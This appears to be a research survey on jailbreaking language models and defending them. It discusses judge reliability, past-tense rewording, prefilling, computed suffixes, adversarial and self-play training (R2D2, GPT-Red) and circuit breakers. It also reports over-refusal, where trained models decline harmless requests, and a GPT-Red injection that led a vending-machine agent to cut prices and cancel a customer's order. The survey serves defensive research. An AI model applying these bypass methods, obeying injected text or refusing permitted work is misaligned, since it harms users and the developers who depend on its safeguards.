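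The formula's other weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a best-of-N figure means something only if the attempts differ, and it traces such differences to randomness in either the prompt or the system under attack. If someone sends the same prompt 500 times to a system that always gives the same reply, the 500 attempts amount to one. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, gains from repeated attempts, since $p$ rises as they learn. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel scored badly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them. A developer who measured only the early attempts would have badly underestimated the attack.

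### When the judge is wrong

The crudest way to judge an attack is to count any reply that lacks stock refusal phrases as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used this method on an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and got a success rate of 96.0% across three small open models. With a stricter judge, the rate was 2.7%. They read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

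A reply like that complies without helping anyone. To deal with such empty jailbreaks, Souly and colleagues published a scoring method called StrongREJECT in 2024, which Nguyen and colleagues adapted for their stricter judge. A model rates how specific a reply is ($s$) and how convincing it is ($c$), each from 1 to 5, and records whether it is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$). The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

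A refusal scores 0, and so does a vague, unconvincing answer. A reply rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75, above the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used for success. This scoring is clearly better than searching for refusal phrases, but a convincing answer can still be wrong. False instructions for a dangerous procedure give no useful help to someone who follows them, and a judge without the relevant expertise may miss the errors.

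Judges differ in more than strictness, and the choice of judge can decide which attack looks most dangerous. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 62.7% to the translation attack but 0% to an attack that uses nested fictional scenes. The StrongREJECT-style judge gave the nested-scenes attack 37.3%.

Biroli had people check the judges' verdicts without seeing them. They agreed that a reply was harmful in only 14% of the cases flagged by one judge, and in 79% of those flagged by another. They also considered 3% of the replies that both judges had passed to be harmful. The judges passed about 95% of all replies, so if that 3% rate held across all the passed replies, the judges missed more harmful replies than they caught. The 3% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1% to 9%.

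A judge's false alarms matter more when an attack is repeated, because they accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. If a model never gives harmful help but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its replies at random, then after 500 attempts per request the attack will appear to succeed on about 92% of requests. A best-of-N result is therefore reliable only if the judge's error rate on harmless replies is very low.

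An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the judge. In tests against StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model got a high score by repeating a string many times. Because this exploited a quirk of the scoring, the result is very little evidence about the defence.

Using two judges helps only if someone also checks both against human judgments. Deniz and colleagues rescored their whole evaluation with a second judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. Their results are therefore unlikely to come from one judge's peculiarities, but both judges could share a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues add that two judges can report the same overall success rate while disagreeing about individual replies.

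### Success rate, expert time or money

Even if every response is judged correctly, an attack's success rate doesn't measure the effort behind it. An attack that succeeds on every request scores 100% whether it took ten minutes or ten weeks to develop. The rate is still easy to measure and useful for comparing two versions of a model tested with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unaltered request as many attempts as the attack gets, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying again. They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts.

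Evaluators can instead measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak. That time includes studying the defence and adapting to it, and the attacker can reuse the resulting jailbreak. A single success is much less useful to an attacker. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), prompts that had worked once worked again only 30% of the time on average for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

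The time experts take to break a model also has problems as a measure. Few people have the skill, their ability varies widely, and anyone who broke the previous model starts with an advantage. If they find nothing in the time allowed, the result is only a lower bound on how long those particular people would need.

Measuring an attack's cost in dollars puts human work and computing on one scale. If an attempt costs $c$ dollars and succeeds with probability $p$, independent attempts cost $c/p$ dollars per success on average. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of 0.5%, that is two dollars. The figure changes with the price of computing and leaves out anything that isn't billed, such as the risk of losing an account. Anyone reporting the figure also needs to state what the money bought, because the cost of a universal jailbreak is spread over every use by anyone who has a copy, until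 the developer blocks it.

People disagree about whether making attacks harder is a real gain partly because they apply different standards. Nasr and colleagues apply the standard of computer security, under which a defence is not truly secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. They also accept that imperfect filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. For a developer worried about casual misuse, making an attack require a hundred times more resources is valuable even if experts still succeed. It is much less reassuring when one successful attack could do enormous harm, since a determined attacker may be willing to commit those resources.

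The best evidence of a lasting gain would be a repeated comparison of the effort needed to break the old and new models. The attackers would know about the new training, have time to adapt to it, and be able to use both manual attacks and automated search. Evaluators would check whether the answers were actually useful and also measure over-refusal. The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold gap in expert effort is closer to this standard than any score on a fixed list of prompts.

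## Does training on attacks protect against new attacks?

The most direct response to a jailbreak is to train the model to refuse it. Developers can collect attacks that have already worked, pair each one with a refusal, and add the pairs to the training data. They can also run an automated attacker throughout training to generate attacks aimed at the model's current weaknesses. Either way, the model usually learns to resist the attacks it trained on, but it is much less certain how far that resistance extends to other attacks.

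### Adding known attacks to the training data

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a weakness in refusal training and then fixed it, showing both the benefits and the drawbacks of training on attacks. They had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, and tried 20 rewordings of each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. A single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for the small open-weight model Llama-3 8B.

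This is a plain case of mismatched generalisation, since the requests contained no encoding or strange text. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less often, on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% of those to Claude. Refusal training does tend to carry over between human languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect this is because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to represent the past and the present differently.

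The study also found that GPT-4o resisted an old attack far better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was more vulnerable to the new one. Suffixes computed on Vicuna, the open model that Zou and colleagues had attacked, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. By the same judge's count, past-tense rewording worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

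To fix this weakness, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, and they varied the number of these conversations.

| Share of refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attacks that worked | Harmless requests refused |
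|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The harmless requests were borderline ones on the same topics as the harmful ones. Every run used the same 394 refusals, so only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from about 19,000 examples in the 2% run to about 900 in the 30% run. The 5% run stopped every attack, but its model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% run was a better compromise than Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and failed on 27% of the harmful ones. The researchers expected more data to improve the trade-off.

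The fix worked on requests about new subjects, but those requests took the same form as the training examples, so the experiment is no evidence that the fix would work on another kind of rewording. Someone also had to discover the weakness before anyone could write the 394 examples.

### Which attacks are worth training on?

Each batch of refusals added to training can make a model overcautious, so developers have a reason to be selective about which attacks they train on. The attacks that break the model most often seem a natural choice. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, using ten types of attack on Llama-3-8B. They ranked the types by how often each one broke the undefended model, then ranked them again by how much safer the model became when they defended it using that type alone.

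The rankings of attacks by success and by usefulness had a Spearman correlation of only 0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Computed suffixes were the most successful attack, at 62%, but ranked seventh for usefulness. Role-play never broke the undefended model but ranked second for usefulness.

This is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. The defence put examples in the model's prompt and did not change its weights. With only ten attacks, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The attacks also differed little in usefulness. The most useful gave a safety score of 0.904 out of 1, and the seventh most useful gave 0.846.

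An attack's usefulness also depends on what else is in the training data, because two attacks that expose the same weakness are partly redundant. Zhou and colleagues account for this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. Imagine adding the attacks to the defence one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the safety score rises when attack $a_i$ joins. The attack's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

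$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{a_i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks, $\pi$ is one ordering of them, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of attacks before $a_i$ in that ordering, and $v$ is the safety score of a model defended with a given set. Suppose each of two attacks would raise the score by 0.4 on its own, but whichever comes second adds nothing. Each adds 0.4 in one ordering and 0 in the other, so each has a value of 0.2.

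Ten attacks can form 1,024 sets, and an exact calculation requires building and testing a defended model for each one. Zhou and colleagues instead tested a sample of the sets and trained a small model to predict the scores of the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B with real adversarial training, testing about 150 sets was enough for the predictions to correlate at 0.91 with the true scores.

Attacks with high individual values don't always work well together, so the researchers also searched for good sets directly. On a third model, again using examples in the prompt, the two most successful attacks made a worse defence than random pairs, scoring 0.57 against 0.62. The best pair the search found scored 0.85. When the defence could use four attacks, choosing them by success rate came closer to the best set, scoring 0.86 against 0.94. Success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model needs to learn,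 though it has some use.

### Generating attacks during training

A fixed collection also goes stale. Once the model resists the attacks in it, they have little left to teach. The remedy is the one that helped in image recognition, computing new attacks as the model learns, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the goal in its standard form:

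$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a request, $y$ is the reply the developer wants, and $D$ is the set of such pairs.
- $\delta$ is a change that the attacker makes to the request, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes it may choose from.
- $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is high when the model's output is far from $y$.
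- The inner $\max$ means that the attacker picks the most damaging change it can find.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages the damage over all the requests, and the outer $\min$ means that training adjusts the weights to make this average as small as possible.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker has to search again whenever the weights change. The formula also gives no guarantee about changes outside $T(x)$.

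Searching again is the expensive part. When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to train against the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, they found that one suffix took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip, even for a small model. Their method, R2D2, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them a little at a time. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
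2. Improve each one with five rounds of suffix search against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss below, and return the improved attacks to the pool.

$$L = -\log(1-p_{\text{comply}}) \;-\; \log p_{\text{refuse}} \;+\; L_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term trains the model to lower $p_{\text{comply}}$, the probability of the agreeable opening the attack is designed to produce. This term is about 2.3 when the probability is 0.9 and almost zero when it is 0.01. The second term trains the model to give a fixed refusal, and the third trains it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. Every 50 steps, the researchers restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight chips.

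Suffix search, the attack R2D2 trained on, succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% against a Llama 2 chatbot nearly twice its size. Every other attack in *HarmBench* also succeeded less often than against a similar model without R2D2, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike suffix search, such as PAIR, which rewrites requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad robustness might require training on several kinds of attack.

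Later attacks undid most of the gain. In April 2024, two months after *HarmBench* appeared, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) first reported an attack adapted to R2D2 that succeeded on all 50 test requests. That July, rewording requests in the past tense succeeded on 98% of requests to R2D2 according to one judge and 56% according to a stricter one, although the attack was not designed for that model.

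The training also made the model refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, and that the model had learned to refuse commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request was phrased as a polite question. It also refused harmful commands but answered harmful requests phrased as polite questions. Standard tests of usefulness did not detect the problem, partly because they ran without the chat formatting used in the safety tests, so the results did not show whether the model was both safe and useful in the same format.

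### Attacking embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues designed an inner search that needs much less computation because the attack no longer has to be real text. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can be changed slightly, like the pixels of an image, so an attacker with the weights can directly calculate which small shift would make a harmful reply more likely, instead of trying thousands of word substitutions.

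Their training takes ten such steps for each request, keeps every embedding within a set distance of its starting point, and then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. Computing one attack this way takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. R2D2's whole training run used about 299 times as much computation.

Training on shifted embeddings also helped against attacks made of words, even though the shifted embeddings generally match no actual words. On the same family of models, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2. One version of the method, applied to Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, stopped every attack in the main tests. When the researchers repeated the training without the embedding attacks, robustness didn't improve, so the attacks were responsible for the gain.

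These results come from testing existing attacks on 40 requests. An attack that failed on all 40 could still have a true success rate of about 7%. PAIR still often worked on two of the other models. Allowing larger shifts during training made models more robust but less useful.

Several researchers have built on the idea, some by perturbing the network's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for why the protection transfers to text attacks. In a simplified model, it derives a limit on the damage a text attack can do, and the limit tightens as the shift permitted in training grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor called MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the training and uses a similar amount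 of compute. The same paper cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length protects against much longer ones. So training can protect against attacks it didn't include, at least when they differ from the training attacks in a simple way.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

A language model can attack in more varied ways than fixed procedures such as suffix search and embedding shifts, and reinforcement learning can make it better at attacking. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained such an attacker in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, rewarding it for variety as well as success. In self-play, the defending model trains alongside the attacker, so each side's progress makes the other's task harder.

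*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests, trying to disguise the harmful half and make the harmless half look suspicious. The defender replies, and a separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns points when the defender gets these wrong, so the defender does badly if it refuses everything.

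The researchers also proved that the defender never gives a harmful reply if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so no attack can push its score below zero at equilibrium, and harmful replies score below zero. This guarantee depends on the judge being right about what is harmful and on training reaching the equilibrium, which the researchers say is hard in practice.

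Their results fell well short of it. On a set of adversarial requests called WildJailbreak, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded 74% of the time before self-play and 37% after it. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 51%, so training against an opponent that changes did help. PAIR's success rate fell from 22% to 11%, but the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell only from 76% to 66%.

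Self-play also helped the attacker find more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

However, a changing opponent doesn't always keep attacks varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) used a method called AdvGRPO, which alternates between training two separate models. It compared AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and a third method, AdvGame, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The first three columns of numbers show how often attacks succeeded. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that users shared online.

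| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGRPO left the model almost as willing as the original to answer harmless requests, but it protected much less against DAN than against HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, so the defender had little practice with others. They tried two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording varied, but neither solved the problem, because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy.

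Training against a stronger attacker, with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, also cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%.

The figures in the Self-RedTeam row are somewhat uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues took them from the AdvGame paper, but Liu and colleagues reported a better result for the same base model, with 22% on DAN and 96% of harmless requests answered.

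### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. In July 2026 the company presented a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. One round of training goes like this:

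1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attack (such as leaking private data) and a place to put the attack, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. It can do this several times before submitting a final version.
3. Automated checks throw out attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
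4. The defender works on its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Early versions of GPT-Red tended to settle on one style of attack when they faced a single defender. The team therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, which rewarded GPT-Red for finding each one's weaknesses. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, its leading model in July 2026.

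Most of this work concerns prompt injection. OpenAI also uses that term for a user's message that overrides the instructions of OpenAI or of the developer whose app the model is running in, and calls this kind "direct". It resembles a jailbreak because the user is the attacker, but what the model gives away may be harmless, such as a secret number or a banned word. GPT-Red did train on jailbreaks that seek dangerous content, with a reward based on how close the reply came to the most harmful possible answer. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks using images all received less training. Their robustness results for GPT-5.6 are all about prompt injection:

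| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for a public competition | Resisted all |
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition's scenarios, with feedback | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

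The last row is the most informative about new attacks. For one of these tests, the team sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For another, they kept all programming tasks out of the robustness training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, so the training carried over, but far less completely than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

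GPT-Red is a capable attacker. In the competition's scenarios, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's blog post *GPT‑Red* (2026). Some of that gap may reflect its ability to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5 with no special training roughly matched the people when it had to write a single attack without feedback, and did considerably better when it could try attacks on the defender. GPT-Red also got a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut a price, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order.

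Outsiders can check only part of this. They can attack GPT-5.6 and rerun tests based on public collections of attacks. They can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal to prevent misuse, or inspect the private test sets behind the most striking figures. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and that its added robustness doesn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but these claims also rest partly on tests the company designed.

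The comparison with GPT-5.1 also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, since the two models differ in many other ways. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also contributed to the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. A smaller controlled experiment provides better evidence about cause. Wallace and colleagues trained the same kind of defender against different attackers, and the defender became most robust when its attacker was learning too.

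### Does a wider search solve the problem?

Sceptics argue that such training protects a model only against the kinds of attack that the search covers. Their best example is R2D2, which nearly stopped suffix search but failed against other kinds of attack. GPT-5.1 is another example. OpenAI had trained it to put developers' instructions above text from less trusted sources, yet injections that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded about 95% of the time.

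Training on attacks can also protect against kinds of attack that the training didn't include. Embedding training helped against attacks made of real words, and GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks on types of task that its robustness training had left out. Protection seems to weaken gradually as attacks become less like the training examples.

Supporters of automated attackers reply that a wider search leaves fewer unfamiliar attacks. GPT-Red is good evidence for this, because an early version found a new kind of attack by itself, which was to imitate a model's reasoning. Further training then cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to about 4%. Another research team found the same weakness at about the same time, so outside attackers could have used it too. If OpenAI had trained only on collected attacks, it would have had to wait for someone to discover and report this one.

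But people still limit the search by choosing the tasks, the goals, the places where the attacker may write and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. During training, GPT-Red could change only one tool's response, or a few files, in each task, so the search would not cover an attack spread across several web pages and emails, however much computing power OpenAI used. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. Extra computing power also can't make up for an attacker that keeps repeating itself, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

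The other difficulty is that attackers can widen their search too. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, attackers from later in training were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender. GPT-5.6's 0.05% failure rate was measured against GPT-Red, which had finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. GPT-Red could still adjust individual attacks to the new model, but it hadn't trained against that model for thousands of rounds. Even at a 0.05% failure rate, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

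OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers. A fair test of how long GPT-5.6's gains last would be to train one of these attackers against a copy of GPT-5.6 with frozen weights, and to report how much computing power the attacker needed before its attacks began to succeed.

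## Can training reach deeper than the first words of a reply?

Adversarial training prepares a model for hostile prompts, but a prefilling attack can leave the prompt unchanged. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a prompt that works or disguise the request. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, because the model treats the start of its reply as more text to extend, and several companies also allow it through their programming interfaces. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced the attack's success to the fact that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

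### Measuring refusal token by token

Refusals tend to open in the same few ways. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B used a single phrase 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues also tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, by starting their replies with the opening words of a refusal. Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without these words and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with them, depending on the phrase. For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. After pretraining alone, these models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by making one short phrase very likely.

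To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team needed to compare a chat model with its base version deep inside a harmful answer. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to each of the 330 instructions. They then fed each instruction and the first part of its answer to both versions of a model and compared the two predictions for the next token, repeating this at every position $k$. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

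$$D_k=\sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. The divergence is zero when the chat and base models give every token the same probability. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave them 99% and 1% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 2.2.

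For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model's predictions and the base model's was high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards, so once such an answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training makes the harmful opening $h_1$ almost impossible, the probability of the whole harmful answer is almost zero, even if the model would always complete the answer after that opening. A developer who tests the model with harmful requests will see it refuse almost every time. But an attacker who supplies the opening bypasses the only step that training changed. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain instructions, but prefilling its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer worked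 42.1% of the time, and prefilling it with forty worked 57.0% of the time.

Computed suffixes exploit the same weakness, since they are usually found by searching for text that makes an agreeable opening likely. This weakness also helps explain why asking Llama 2 the same thing a hundred times can be enough to get past its refusals. Random sampling occasionally produces a reply that doesn't open with the usual refusal phrase, and the model then has little tendency to return to refusing.

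Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mostly changes the first words of a reply. First, people who write example replies don't write ones that begin with dangerous instructions and then break off. Second, in reinforcement learning the reward model scores the assistant's own replies, and an assistant that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. Both reasons are plausible, but the token measurements show only where the change is, not its cause.

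### Replies that start badly and recover

The proposed remedy is to write the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a number $k$. Half the time it is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.
2. Put the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer into the model's reply.
3. Train the model to continue with the refusal, even in the middle of a sentence.
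4. Mix in harmless requests, paired with the answers the model gave before this training, so that its ordinary behaviour stays the same.

The loss combines the two kinds of example, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The left-hand term is small when the model $\pi_\theta$ gives the refusal a high probability after a bad start. The right-hand term is small when the model still gives its old answer $y'$ to a harmless request $x'$. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful examples to fine-tune a finished chat model, rather than training one from scratch.

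| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed suffix (two sets of requests) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings (two sets of requests) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

After retraining, the model also diverged more from the base model later in its replies, so the training did reach deeper. It remained almost as useful, since in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the retraining.

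The prefilling test was close to the training, though, because every prefill was the plain beginning of a harmful answer and shorter than the hundred tokens that training covered. The suffixes are a better test of general protection, because the training examples contained no suffixes. Nearly one in five still worked. An attacker who knew about the remedy could also search for a suffix that makes a longer stretch of harmful text likely, instead of just an agreeable opening.

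Later researchers used the token-by-token measurement to check other methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with ordinary preference training on three models, and measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the staged schedule, which also made the models better at resisting prefilling. The depth of safety training therefore doesn't depend entirely on examples of broken-off replies.

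A model's activations can still show that a reply is harmful when the reply is well under way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found only a weak signal of harmfulness at the reply's own tokens. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations at that marker clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer the longer the reply had run.

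### Circuit breakers

Other researchers, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), trained the activations directly in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Several of them had also computed the first transferable suffixes. The team reasoned that an attacker can get a harmful answer in countless ways, but that the activations producing the answer don't depend on the method. If so, a developer needs examples of harmful answers but not a list of attacks.

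The method uses two sets of text. The harmful set contains harmful replies. For models that already refuse, the team removed the requests that prompted those replies, so training acts on the state the model enters after an attacker gets past its refusal and leaves the refusal alone. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations and innocent requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, the team added refusals to the harmless set so that the model would keep refusing.

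A frozen copy of the original model supplies the old activations, $a_0$ on harmful text and $b_0$ on harmless text. The model in training has activations $a$ and $b$ on the same text, and each set has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{harm}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a\cdot a_0}{\|a\|\,\|a_0\|}\right)\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\|b-b_0\|$$

The fraction in $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activations were (4, 0), new ones of (3, 3) would give a loss of about 0.71 and new ones of (0, 3) would give 0. The $\max$ means that the model gains nothing by turning further. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is simply the distance between the old and new activations, so any change on harmless text costs something. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

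$$L=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{harm}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{keep}}$$

Training starts with all the weight on the loss for harmful text and ends with equal weight on both losses. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, its activations should shift to a state that is useless for continuing that answer, and the reply should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. For comparison, they included a Mistral model trained with R2D2, the method that keeps a pool of suffixes. That model's training differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

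| Attack success | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With R2D2 | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Computed suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Shifted embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

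R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against suffixes, which it had trained on, and against requests in other languages, but worse against every other attack in the study. Training with circuit breakers used no attacks. It lowered Llama-3's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.05 to 8.00.

The low success rates for attacks that could shift the embeddings by any amount were soon overturned. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) pointed out that in other fields an attack with that much freedom should always succeed, so a success rate of 9.6% suggested that the attack was weak. (Schwinn had also worked on the rival embedding training of Xhonneux and colleagues.) They changed the optimiser and started the search from meaningful text, which raised success from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. They then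 generated 20 replies per request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful, which raised the rate to 100% on both models with no further tuning.

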